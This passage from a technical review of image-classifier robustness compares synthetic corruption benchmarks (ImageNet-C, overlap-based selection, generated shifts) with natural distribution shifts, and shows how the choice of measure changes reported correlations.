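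A larger network shows the same problem more clearly. A ResNeXt-101 trained with both augmentations has an mCE of 44.5, better than the 51.7 of the same network pre-trained on a billion Instagram pictures. On renditions, however, the augmented network has an error of 47.9 percent and the Instagram one 24.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that Instagram users post many drawings and other renditions, so ImageNet-R may not contain a new kind of image for that network. That is a fair reason to leave the Instagram network out of a test of generalisation, but someone choosing between the two by mCE to classify cartoons would still have picked the worse one.

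### Photographs with real blur

Renditions are an indirect test because ImageNet-C was not designed to imitate renditions such as embroidery. Four of its corruptions do imitate blur, and Hendrycks and colleagues collected a natural counterpart to these called Real Blurry Images. It contains 1,000 photographs in 100 ImageNet classes, which they found by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry".

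The next table compares the average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs with the error on these photographs, both in percent.

| ResNet-50 version | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Style transfer | 61 | 56.7 |
| Full ImageNet collection | 59 | 54.8 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |

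The two columns rank the networks in nearly the same order, which supports using synthetic blur in place of real blur to choose between models. However, only about a third of the improvement carries over, since using both augmentations lowers the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7.0 points on real blur.

With only 1,000 photographs, small differences in error rate could be due to chance. Assuming that one network is right and the other wrong on 20 percent of the photographs, the 95 percent margin on the difference between their error rates is about 2.8 points. The combined method's gain of 7.0 points is well outside that margin, but the gains from speckle noise (1.8 points) and style transfer (2.0 points) are within it.

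Hendrycks and colleagues compare raw error rates without accounting for standard accuracy, which weakens the evidence from AugMix used on its own. AugMix lowered the network's ordinary ImageNet error by 1.4 points, and learning from the full ImageNet collection lowered it by 1.5. Their gains on real blur were also similar, at 4.3 and 3.9 points, although AugMix had gained nearly twice as much on synthetic blur. Its extra robustness to synthetic blur made no visible difference on the real photographs. This objection does not apply to the combined method, which did best on real blur even though its ordinary error was slightly worse than the plain network's (24.2 percent against 23.9).

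The published table's row for the larger ResNet-152 probably gives the four synthetic blur errors on the wrong scale. It lists them as 67, 81, 66 and 74 percent, with an average of 58, but those four numbers average 72. They match the network's scores in the paper's main ImageNet-C table, which are divided by AlexNet's errors, while the other rows hold plain error rates. Converting them back, with the ResNet-50's two sets of scores as a guide, gives about 54, 66, 52 and 59. These do average 58, so the listed average is probably right. Comparing the four listed errors with the ResNet-50's 61, 73, 61 and 64 would wrongly suggest that the larger network does worse on synthetic blur.

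Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from these results that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". This conclusion goes further than the data, because Real Blurry Images covers only blur, which accounts for four of the 15 corruptions. It does not test robustness to real fog, snow or low-light camera noise.

### Shopfronts in France and half-hidden clothes

Hendrycks and colleagues also looked for shifts where augmentation would fail, and found two. They built the datasets for both so that a researcher can change one condition at a time without changing texture, which most earlier test sets did not allow.

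StreetView StoreFronts contains images of businesses cropped from Google StreetView, in 20 classes such as bakery, dentist and car wash. The training set has 200,000 images from the United States, Mexico and Canada, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. Each of the other test sets differs from it in either year, camera or country.

The plain ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2 percent of shopfronts when the test images came from the same source as the training images, and 56.7 percent when they came from France. AugMix lowered these error rates to 26.6 and 55.4 percent, while DeepAugment raised them to 30.5 and 59.1 percent. With or without augmentation, the error rate was 28.6 to 29.5 points higher in France. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture and shop design, which a model can't learn from distorted images of American shops.

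An older camera or an earlier year added at most 1.4 points to any network's error. Cameras can differ in sharpness and noise, so the camera shift might have been a good test of the theory, but it raised error so little that augmentation had almost nothing to reduce. The dataset also expired every 30 days under its retention rules, so Hendrycks and colleagues tried only augmentations on it. It is still unknown whether a larger network or more training data would have helped in France.

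DeepFashion Remixed tests networks on changes in how clothes are photographed. The training set has 48,000 images in which the garment is of medium size, partly hidden and seen from the side or back. Eight test sets vary the garment's size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. Pictures can show several garments, so the score is mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks the garments present above those absent. The maximum is 100.

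The plain ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on images like those in its training set and an average of 55.1 on the eight shifted sets, a gap of 22.5 points. AugMix raised the two scores to 80.4 and 57.3, and DeepAugment to 79.7 and 56.3. Neither method narrowed the gap or raised the score on every shifted set (with DeepAugment, the score on small garments fell from 39.4 to 38.3). Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from training images to imitate hidden objects, raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6, less than the 43.2 reached with style transfer, which hides nothing.

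AugMix and DeepAugment were also of little use on ImageNet-A, where together they raised the ResNet-50's accuracy only from 2.2 to 3.9 percent.

### The texture-bias explanation

Hendrycks and colleagues use the texture-bias hypothesis to explain where augmentation helps and where it fails. Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2019 that convolutional networks, which include the ResNets, learn to recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely mainly on shape. They tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. The networks tended to classify the pictures by texture, whereas people tended to classify them by shape.

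If the hypothesis is right, a network that relies on texture will fail when the texture changes, and scrambling textures during training should push it to rely on shape instead. Augmentation should then help on renditions, which have unusual textures, and on blurred photographs, which have lost texture. It should do little for French shopfronts or partly hidden clothes. The main results follow this pattern. Style transfer, the augmentation most clearly aimed at texture, also helped by 5.4 points on renditions, compared with 1.8 for speckle noise.

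Other results fit the texture explanation less well. If reliance on texture were the one weakness behind both shifts, a method that helps on real blur should also help on renditions. Training on the full ImageNet collection cut the error on real blur by 3.9 points but on renditions by only 1.1. Style transfer also did no better than speckle noise on real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues say that larger networks also seem to reduce texture bias, but they infer this from the networks' better scores on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and real blur, which are the scores that texture bias is supposed to explain. Measuring how much each network relies on texture directly would have been a stronger test.

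Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the hypothesis itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that Geirhos and colleagues' mixed pictures strengthened the texture signal by spreading texture over the background as well as the object, and that the texture also contained colour and bits of shape. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

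Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from images and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, removed colour by converting the images to greyscale, and disrupted shape by cutting the images into squares and shuffling the squares. A three-by-three grid breaks up the object's overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts. Twenty people and a range of networks labelled the same 800 images in 16 broad categories.

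A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy on images without texture and 83 percent on images without the overall outline. When the parts were broken up, it kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 percent when the parts were broken up, so much of this dependence comes from older training methods.

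The 80 percent figure probably understates how much texture matters. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter, at a nearly identical setting, leaves about half of the texture in place. They also drew most of the images from those that a ResNet-50 labels most confidently, which are likely to still be labeled correctly after some damage. Still, the gap between 80 and 28 percent is large and hard to reconcile with a network that relies mainly on texture.

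These findings change the explanation for the gains on renditions and real blur, but not the measured gains themselves. Both sets of results fit a looser explanation, that varied augmentation makes a network less dependent on any one kind of local detail, whether texture or the exact form of small parts. This helps when a new kind of image alters such detail. Hendrycks and colleagues already describe the benefit in this broader way in their abstract, as applying to shifts in "texture and local image statistics". The effect of modern training is also a reason to repeat the 2020 comparisons on current networks, because networks that already use a wider range of cues may gain less from AugMix or DeepAugment.

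### The reply from Taori and colleagues

Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their study of 204 models. They confirmed the main result using effective robustness, the stricter measure. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 with both DeepAugment and AugMix is 10.2 points above what its standard accuracy predicts, and the ResNeXt-101 with both is 11.2 points above. On ImageNet-C, the same two networks exceed their predicted accuracy by 14.2 and 13.2 points. DeepAugment brought no such gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

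They then asked whether corruption robustness predicts robustness to renditions across models in general. For all the non-standard models, the correlation is 0.35, so corruption robustness accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in a linear fit. For the models with a robustness intervention other than adversarial training, the correlation is 0.76, so it accounts for about 58 percent.

The lower figure comes from pooling models that became robust to renditions in different ways. Some of the Instagram models are up to 29.1 points above the line on ImageNet-R, possibly because they had seen renditions in training, while other models with extra data are at or below it. One adversarially trained network is 22.7 points above the line, though its average accuracy on corrupted images is slightly below that of a plain ResNet-50. A single straight line is bound to fit all these models badly.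 The 0.76 is more relevant to someone choosing between augmentations for a network trained on ImageNet alone.

This evidence also deserves some caution. Taori and colleagues noticed the trend in a scatter plot and then calculated the correlation for that group, so it still needs to be tested on models that were not used to find it. The group is also less varied than its size suggests. The non-adversarial interventions in their list include 27 networks made from nine older ones, each in three versions that differ only in the size of a built-in smoothing filter. Their reply covers only renditions, so they have not independently checked the results on real blur.

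The two groups agree on most of the facts. Both find that an augmentation which never uses the test corruptions can improve accuracy on ImageNet-C and on renditions by far more than standard accuracy predicts. They also report similar failures. Taori and colleagues found no benefit on ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and in odd rooms, and Hendrycks and colleagues found hardly any on images from France or of half-hidden clothes. Their results on extra training data mostly agree too, although the groups seem to disagree about it. In both papers, training on the full ImageNet collection did little for accuracy on renditions and training on Instagram pictures improved it a great deal, but both groups warn that the Instagram pictures may contain renditions.

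They still differ on how much weight to give corruption scores. Taori and colleagues argue that an average over many corruptions is not a comprehensive measure of robustness, because it fails to predict robustness to several of the natural shifts they tested. Hendrycks and colleagues regard ImageNet-C as validated, but they too advise against relying on one benchmark and recommend testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

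## The case for choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

Hendrycks et al. and Taori et al. disagree about how well corruption scores predict robustness to natural shifts, but both mostly score a network by its average over a long list of corruptions. A third view is that the problem lies in the choice of corruptions and the averaging. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, point out that researchers usually pick a benchmark's corruptions arbitrarily, with no objective test for which to include. If some corruptions predict natural shifts and others do not, a better-chosen set could be a useful proxy even though the usual average is a poor one.

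### Correlations for single corruptions

In an appendix, Taori and colleagues calculate each corruption's correlation with each natural shift. As in their main analysis, they compare effective robustness and exclude the standard models. The table shows results for seven corruptions, measured on the published ImageNet-C files, and for the average over all corruptions. Its last column uses the strict video test, which also counts the neighbouring frames.

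| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Colour saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
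| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Average over all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

(The averages for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet differ slightly from the 0.24 and −0.01 that Taori and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper.)

Robustness to brightness changes accounts for about 31 percent of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.56) and 23 percent on ObjectNet, far more than average robustness over all corruptions does. Picking the largest of 38 correlations tends to exaggerate its strength, but with 120 unrelated models, the largest would typically reach only about 0.2 by chance. These models are related, which raises that figure, though probably not as far as 0.56.

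No corruption predicts every shift. Robustness to Gaussian noise does not predict robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, but its correlation with robustness on the strict ImageNet-Vid-Robust test is 0.71. The correlation for contrast is −0.61. Adversarially trained networks probably explain much of the pattern on this video test. They beat the standard line there by 6.7 points on average, and Taori and colleagues also found that they become less robust to contrast changes. These networks can therefore produce a negative correlation between contrast robustness and video robustness even if neither causes the other.

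ImageNet-C gives little weight to the corruptions that best predict ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Three of its 15 corruptions are noise and only one is brightness, while saturation is one of four extra corruptions meant for development. Reweighting the corruptions might therefore improve the prediction, although Taori and colleagues caution that training on brightness changes does not make models much more robust to these shifts.

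### The same corruption with and without saved files

These correlations depend heavily on whether the classifier reads the corrupted images from the published files or takes them directly from memory. With the published files, the correlation between brightness and ObjectNet is 0.48. When Taori and colleagues brightened the images in memory, without saving them, it was 0.11. The correlation falls from 0.43 to 0.08 for saturation and from 0.40 to −0.07 for Gaussian blur. Of the 18 corruptions they tested both ways, 17 correlate better with ObjectNet when read from the files. The exception is zoom blur, at 0.21 from the files and 0.23 in memory.

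JPEG compression is the obvious candidate explanation, since the published files are compressed and the images in memory are not. But Taori and colleagues also wrote their own fast versions of the corruptions for the in-memory tests, so the two sets of images may differ in other ways. Saving the in-memory images as JPEG files and testing again would separate the two explanations. The effect is also uneven. For Gaussian blur and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the correlation is nearly the same, at 0.65 with the published files and 0.67 with the in-memory images.

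This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to select corruptions by their correlations. Without the saved files, the best single predictor of ObjectNet is zoom blur, and its correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation.

### Measuring how much two corruptions overlap

Selecting corruptions by their correlation with a natural test set requires having that test set, and corruptions are supposed to avoid the work of collecting one. Laugros and colleagues instead proposed a criterion that needs only corrupted images. They say two corruptions overlap if networks that are robust to one also tend to be robust to the other. A benchmark with many overlapping corruptions measures the same kind of robustness several times.

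To score the overlap between corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of one network. The standard copy learns from clean images only. For $m_1$, half the images in each training batch have corruption $c_1$, and for $m_2$, half have $c_2$. They then test all three copies on clean images and on both corruptions, and divide each corrupted accuracy by the same network's clean accuracy to get a robustness score, $R$. The overlap score is

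$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested corruption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard network's robustness score on blur is 0.50, and that training on blur raises it to 0.90 while training on noise raises it to 0.70. Noise training then brings half the benefit of blur training. If blur training brings a fifth of the benefit of noise training when the test images are noisy, the overlap is the average of 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.35. The overlap is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 for corruptions that do not help each other.

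Laugros and colleagues calculated this for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two network designs, which gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlap strongly. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, also overlap strongly with one another.

If several ImageNet-C corruptions test the same ability, methods that score well on the benchmark should improve most on those corruptions. To check this, researchers split the benchmark into the eight corruptions that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error by 22 points on the first group and 10 on the second, while AugMix lowered it by 15 and 8. Both methods help on both groups, but a single average doesn't show how much of the gain comes from noise and blur.

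They also found two corruptions that do not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One paints a border of a single shade around the image, and the other covers a randomly placed square. DeepAugment made the ResNet-50 worse on both, raising its corruption error from 53 to 60 on borders and from 63 to 72 on squares. It greatly improved the model's results on ImageNet-C, so testing only on that benchmark would miss this loss.

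### Six categories and three rules

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) used the overlap score to develop a method for building benchmarks. They started with 40 candidate corruptions and calculated the overlap of every pair, which gave each corruption a profile of 40 scores. They then used K-means clustering to group corruptions with similar profiles, raising the number of groups until the average correlation between profiles in the same group passed 0.5, which happened at six groups.

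Five of the categories make visual sense: spatial transformations, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture of corruptions that overlap much less with each other. Laugros and colleagues expect it would split into finer categories if they added more candidate corruptions.

They checked the categories on 21 other networks, 15 with some special training or design and six plain counterparts. They measured how much each corruption lowered each network's accuracy, then correlated these drops across the networks for pairs of corruptions. The mean correlation was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories. This is good evidence for the grouping, because they had derived the categories from small ResNet-18s trained on 100 classes, and the pattern held in much more varied networks on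 the full ImageNet validation set.

Next they asked which mixture of categories best predicts natural shifts. For each setting in the table below, they drew 1,000 random benchmarks and correlated the 21 networks' average accuracy drop on each benchmark with their accuracy drop on five natural test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Categories covered | Corruptions per category | Total corruptions | Mean correlation with the natural sets |
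|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

The first rule is to choose corruptions from many categories. In a benchmark of six corruptions, drawing them from all six categories instead of two raises the correlation from 0.668 to 0.716. Laugros and colleagues reason that natural shifts change many things at once, such as background, resolution and viewpoint, so a benchmark should too.

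Including more corruptions in the benchmark also helps. With all six categories covered, going from one corruption per category to three raises the correlation from 0.716 to 0.748, since corruptions in the same category are similar but not interchangeable. The gains shrink quickly, though, and a balanced benchmark can have at most 18 corruptions because the smallest category has only three.

The third rule is to represent the categories of corruption evenly. Laugros and colleagues started with benchmarks that had two corruptions per category, then swapped some corruptions to favour certain categories. Mild imbalance only slightly reduced the mean correlation, but in the most lopsided case, where one category supplied seven of the 12 corruptions and the others one each, it fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

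### Comparison with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

As an example, Laugros and colleagues chose the benchmark that follows all three rules and has the least overlap between corruptions within each category. They called it ImageNet-Syn2Nat and compared it with ImageNet-C and its companion set, ImageNet-P, from Hendrycks and Dietterich. ImageNet-P uses sequences of slightly altered images to measure how often a classifier changes its answer from one image to the next.

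Both existing benchmarks had lower mean correlations, 0.702 and 0.650. The table's first column of figures gives the average over the 1,000 random benchmarks with three corruptions from each category.

| Natural test set | Random benchmarks following the rules | ImageNet-Syn2Nat | Better existing benchmark on average | Other existing benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.726 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
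| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.691 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.794 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.814 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| Mean | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

The new benchmarks are clearly better at predicting robustness on ImageNet-A and on the two sets of drawings and other renditions. Both existing benchmarks do better on ImageNetV2, and the results on ObjectNet are close. The new benchmarks' higher mean therefore depends on which natural sets are included, and the existing benchmarks would have had the higher mean on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet alone. Laugros and colleagues note that ImageNetV2 is an exception to the general pattern and leave the reason to later work.

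The differences between correlations are also uncertain because there are only 21 networks. Even if the networks are treated as independent, a correlation of 0.748 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. Comparisons between benchmarks are more precise than this interval suggests, because all the benchmarks were evaluated on the same networks. But the published p-values only test whether each correlation differs from zero, so they don't show whether 0.748 is reliably higher than 0.702.

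Laugros and colleagues used the same 21 networks and five natural sets to establish the rules and to compare the finished benchmarks. This probably inflates the result only a little, because the categories came from other networks, the rules involve just a few choices, and 0.748 is an average over random draws rather than the score of the best one. However, this experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would hold on new networks or new natural shifts. Testing ImageNet-Syn2Nat on those would be much more useful than comparing it again on the old ones.

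These correlations also cannot be compared with those of Taori and colleagues, because Laugros and colleagues measured accuracy drop, which does not remove the influence of standard accuracy. That influence can raise a correlation. Laugros and colleagues state that the networks' standard accuracies are comparable, yet the pool includes a plain ResNet-18 and a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures. In tests by Taori and colleagues, networks of these two types scored 69.8 and 84.2 percent. The comparison with ImageNet-P is further complicated because Laugros and colleagues scored it by its rate of changed answers and the other benchmarks by accuracy drop.

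### Graded shifts from an image generator

Choosing among noise, blur and colour changes is of limited help when the natural shift is a snowstorm or a cartoon. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) generates such pictures with Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from text by removing noise step by step. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts: eight styles, including cartoon, tattoo and plush toy, and six weather conditions, including snow, rain and fog.

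The difficulty is to add snow gradually without replacing the fox under it. For each class and shift, Dünkel and colleagues train a small set of extra weights, $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$, that pushes the generator from, say, "fox" towards "fox in heavy snow". They add these to the generator's ordinary weights $\theta$ with an adjustable strength $s$:

$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

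The picture has no snow at $s = 0$, and the benchmark's highest setting is $s = 2.5$. The extra weights stay off for the first quarter of the generation steps, when the layout takes shape, so the fox mostly keeps its form and position as the snow builds up.

Strong settings can destroy the object, so an automatic filter discards images that no longer match the class description or that differ too much from the unshifted version. The filter cut the collection from 420,000 images to about 192,000. When people checked 300 of the remaining images, they judged three to show the wrong class.

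Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can change with the strength of the shift. One vision transformer, for example, did better than competing models on mild painting styles and worse on strong ones. They saw similar ranking changes with ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. To select corruptions well, researchers therefore have to decide how strong each one should be as well as which ones to include, and averaging over five severities hides that choice.

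To check whether the generated weather resembles real weather, they used OOD-CV, a set of real photographs that includes 500 taken in bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training images and tested it on both kinds of weather. On the generated pictures, its accuracy stayed around 95 percent up to a strength of 1.5 and then fell, most of all in fog. On the real photographs, its accuracy was 68.4 percent overall and lowest in fog, at 62.5 percent. The two fog results agree, but this means little because only 24 of the real photographs show fog, which gives the 62.5 percent figure a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

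Even at the highest strengths, accuracy was higher on the generated pictures than on the real ones. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other problems in the real photographs, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. That is plausible, and their example photographs show such problems, but generated snow may also obscure objects less than real snow does.

In a second check, Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts generated and ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3 to 37.6 percent, while its standard accuracy fell from 80.2 to 78.1 percent. The generated styles evidently share something with real renditions, which is less surprising given that they took their eight styles from ImageNet-R.

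Both checks use a single network, so they can't show whether the classifiers that do best on generated snow also do best on real snow. A laboratory choosing between classifiers needs to know this, which requires testing many classifiers on both and correlating the results, as Laugros and colleagues did for simpler corruptions.

### Real fog and snow in street scenes

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) makes a comparison of this kind for a related task, semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on. It compares how models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, perform on ImageNet-C's types of corruption and on ACDC, which contains real street scenes in fog, in snow and at night. It reports a "very strong positive correlation" between the average over all corruptions and performance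 on the real images, and concludes that "we do not need to go into the wild" to collect them. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) contains nearly the same analysis in similar wording, so it adds no independent confirmation.

The correlation is between raw performance on corrupted images and on naturally shifted ones, so part of it will come from some segmentation models being better overall. Corruptions are also unusually well suited to predicting this real shift, because several of them directly imitate fog, snow or changes of light. The result supports using corruptions to compare models for driving in bad weather, but it gives no reason to expect them to predict performance under a shift like ObjectNet's.

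## How the choice of measure changes the correlation

Laugros and colleagues report that natural robustness, measured on ImageNetV2, correlates with robustness on two corruption benchmarks, at 0.86 for ImageNet-C and 0.92 for ImageNet-P. Taori and colleagues, using the same test set, report a correlation of 0.24 between natural robustness and average robustness to corruptions.

Both groups can be right, because they correlated different quantities in different collections of models. Laugros and colleagues mainly used accuracy drop and studied 21 networks, including some standard models, while Taori and colleagues used effective robustness and studied about 120 networks, with standard models excluded.

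### Five invented models

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure alone can change the correlation. The first three columns give the accuracies of five models, in percent. The other columns are calculated from these accuracies and are in percentage points.

| Standard accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Natural-shift accuracy | Drop on corruptions | Drop on natural shift | Effective robustness, corruptions | Effective robustness, natural shift |
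|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37 | 45 | 23 | 15 | +1 | −1 |
| 65 | 41 | 54 | 24 | 11 | −1 | +2 |
| 70 | 48 | 58 | 22 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 53 | 62 | 22 | 13 | −1 | −2 |
| 80 | 61 | 71 | 19 | 9 | +1 | +1 |

To get a Pearson correlation, subtract each column's mean, multiply the two columns row by row and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares. The raw accuracies have means of 48 and 58, so

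$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{(-11)(-13) + (-7)(-4) + 0 \cdot 0 + 5 \cdot 4 + 13 \cdot 13}{\sqrt{364 \cdot 370}} = \frac{360}{367.0} = 0.98$$

The accuracy drops have means of 22 and 12, which gives

$$r_{\text{drop}} = \frac{1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot (-1) + 0 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1 + (-3)(-3)}{\sqrt{14 \cdot 20}} = \frac{10}{16.7} = 0.60$$

Effective robustness needs a baseline. To keep the arithmetic short, take the best straight line through these same five models, although Taori and colleagues would fit it to separate standard models. The lines are

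$$\text{corruption accuracy} = 1.2 \cdot \text{standard accuracy} - 36$$

$$\text{natural accuracy} = 1.2 \cdot \text{standard accuracy} - 26$$

The model at 65 percent should therefore score 42 on corruptions and 52 on the natural shift. It scores 41 and 54, so its effective robustness is −1 and +2. Both columns of effective robustness have a mean of zero, and their products add up to

$$1 \cdot (-1) + (-1) \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 0 + (-1)(-2) + 1 \cdot 1 = 0$$

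which makes the correlation 0.

Standard accuracy accounts for all of the 0.98 correlation between corruption accuracy and natural accuracy. It has a correlation of 0.994 with corruption accuracy and 0.986 with natural accuracy. When two quantities are related only through a third, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the third, which here is 0.98. Taori and colleagues call standard accuracy a confounder, the statistical term for such a third quantity.

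Using the accuracy drop removes only part of the confounding because the lines have a slope of 1.2. Each extra point of standard accuracy comes with 1.2 extra points on either shifted test, so both drops shrink by 0.2 points and therefore move together. Subtracting standard accuracy would remove its influence completely only if both slopes were 1. If one slope were above 1 and the other below, standard accuracy would make the correlation between the drops more negative.

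### Separating the measure from the pool of models

Published results for real networks are enough for a rough version of the same calculation. Taori and colleagues list results for 14 of the 21 networks that Laugros and colleagues used, or close equivalents, ranging from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures. They report each network's standard accuracy, average accuracy on corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Adding that effective robustness to the accuracy predicted by Recht and colleagues' line gives the network's approximate accuracy on ImageNetV2.

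| Networks | Measure | Approximate correlation between corruptions and ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 matched networks | Accuracy | 0.9 |
| 14 matched networks | Accuracy drop | 0.8 |
| 14 matched networks | Effective robustness | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| About 120 networks | Effective robustness | 0.24 |

The first three rows use the same networks and test results, so they differ only in the measure. The correlation of 0.8 for accuracy drop is close to the lower of the two published figures, even though the corruptions are not exactly those of ImageNet-C. With effective robustness, the correlation falls to about 0.6 if the baseline is drawn through the 14 networks, or 0.5 if it is drawn through ordinary networks from the same list.

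The remaining difference, from 0.5 or 0.6 down to 0.24, comes from the pool of networks. The larger collection has many more networks trained adversarially or on extra data, and in both groups one kind of robustness often comes without the other. Fourteen networks are too few to measure each effect's contribution precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval on a correlation of 0.5 runs from just below zero to about 0.8, so the pool might matter much less, or more, than the table suggests.

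Taori and colleagues also describe the corruption score on one of their axes inconsistently, as effective robustness in the appendix text but as accuracy drop in the captions. This affects the exact size of the correlation more than the argument, because standard accuracy no longer links the two scores once it is removed from the natural score alone.

### Video frames and colour changes

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, reported some of the highest correlations in this literature. They trained each of 12 network designs twice on frames from YouTube videos, once from scratch and once after pretraining on ImageNet. They then tested the 24 networks on synthetically altered versions of each test frame and on the five frames on either side of it, at 15 frames a second.

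Their robustness score counts only images that the network had right before the change. For a change $d$, a network $f$ and a correct label $y$, it is

$$R_d(f) = P\big(f(d(x)) = y \mid f(x) = y\big)$$

Across the 24 networks, robustness to neighbouring frames correlated with robustness to small sideways shifts of the picture (0.97) and to changes in saturation (0.96), hue (0.95) and brightness (0.93). The correlation was 0.65 for Gaussian noise, 0.40 for JPEG compression and −0.10 for pixelation. Gu and colleagues concluded that small shifts and colour changes are good proxies for natural changes in video.

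Accuracy is a confounder in the paper's own plots. More accurate networks were more robust both to neighbouring frames and to changes of saturation, hue and brightness. The networks trained from scratch had accuracies of 72.5 to 80.4 percent, and those pretrained on ImageNet had 83.9 to 88.7 percent. This gap between the two groups is enough to produce a high correlation between any two scores that improve with accuracy. If video robustness and saturation robustness each had a correlation of 0.97 with standard accuracy (an assumed figure), that alone would give them a correlation of 0.94 with each other.

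Counting only the images that a network originally classified correctly does not solve this problem. A stronger network tends to be right by a wider margin, so a small change is less likely to make it wrong.

Gu and colleagues also tried several training techniques, including weight decay and a form of adversarial training, with 25 settings for each. Every resulting network stayed within 1.2 percent of its original standard accuracy. No technique improved video robustness across all 12 network designs, and the gains they list for individual designs were between 0.8 and 1.3 percent. Video robustness varied much less in this experiment than it did between networks of different accuracy.

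After controlling for standard accuracy, Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness to colour changes and stability across video frames, with correlations of 0.26 for saturation and 0.22 for brightness on their strict video test. Confounding is probably not the only reason this differs from Gu and colleagues' result, because Taori and colleagues used different networks and a stricter score, whereas Gu and colleagues averaged over frames. Gaussian noise and JPEG compression were weaker proxies than colour in the earlier study but much better ones in Taori and colleagues' study, probably because it included adversarially trained networks.

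Studies of synthetic corruptions alone had already disagreed about whether more accurate networks are more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich, using relative mCE, found that they were hardly more robust. Gu and colleagues found that more accurate networks were more robust to several colour changes, and attribute the disagreement partly to the two studies' use of different robustness scores.

### How far the straight-line trend extends

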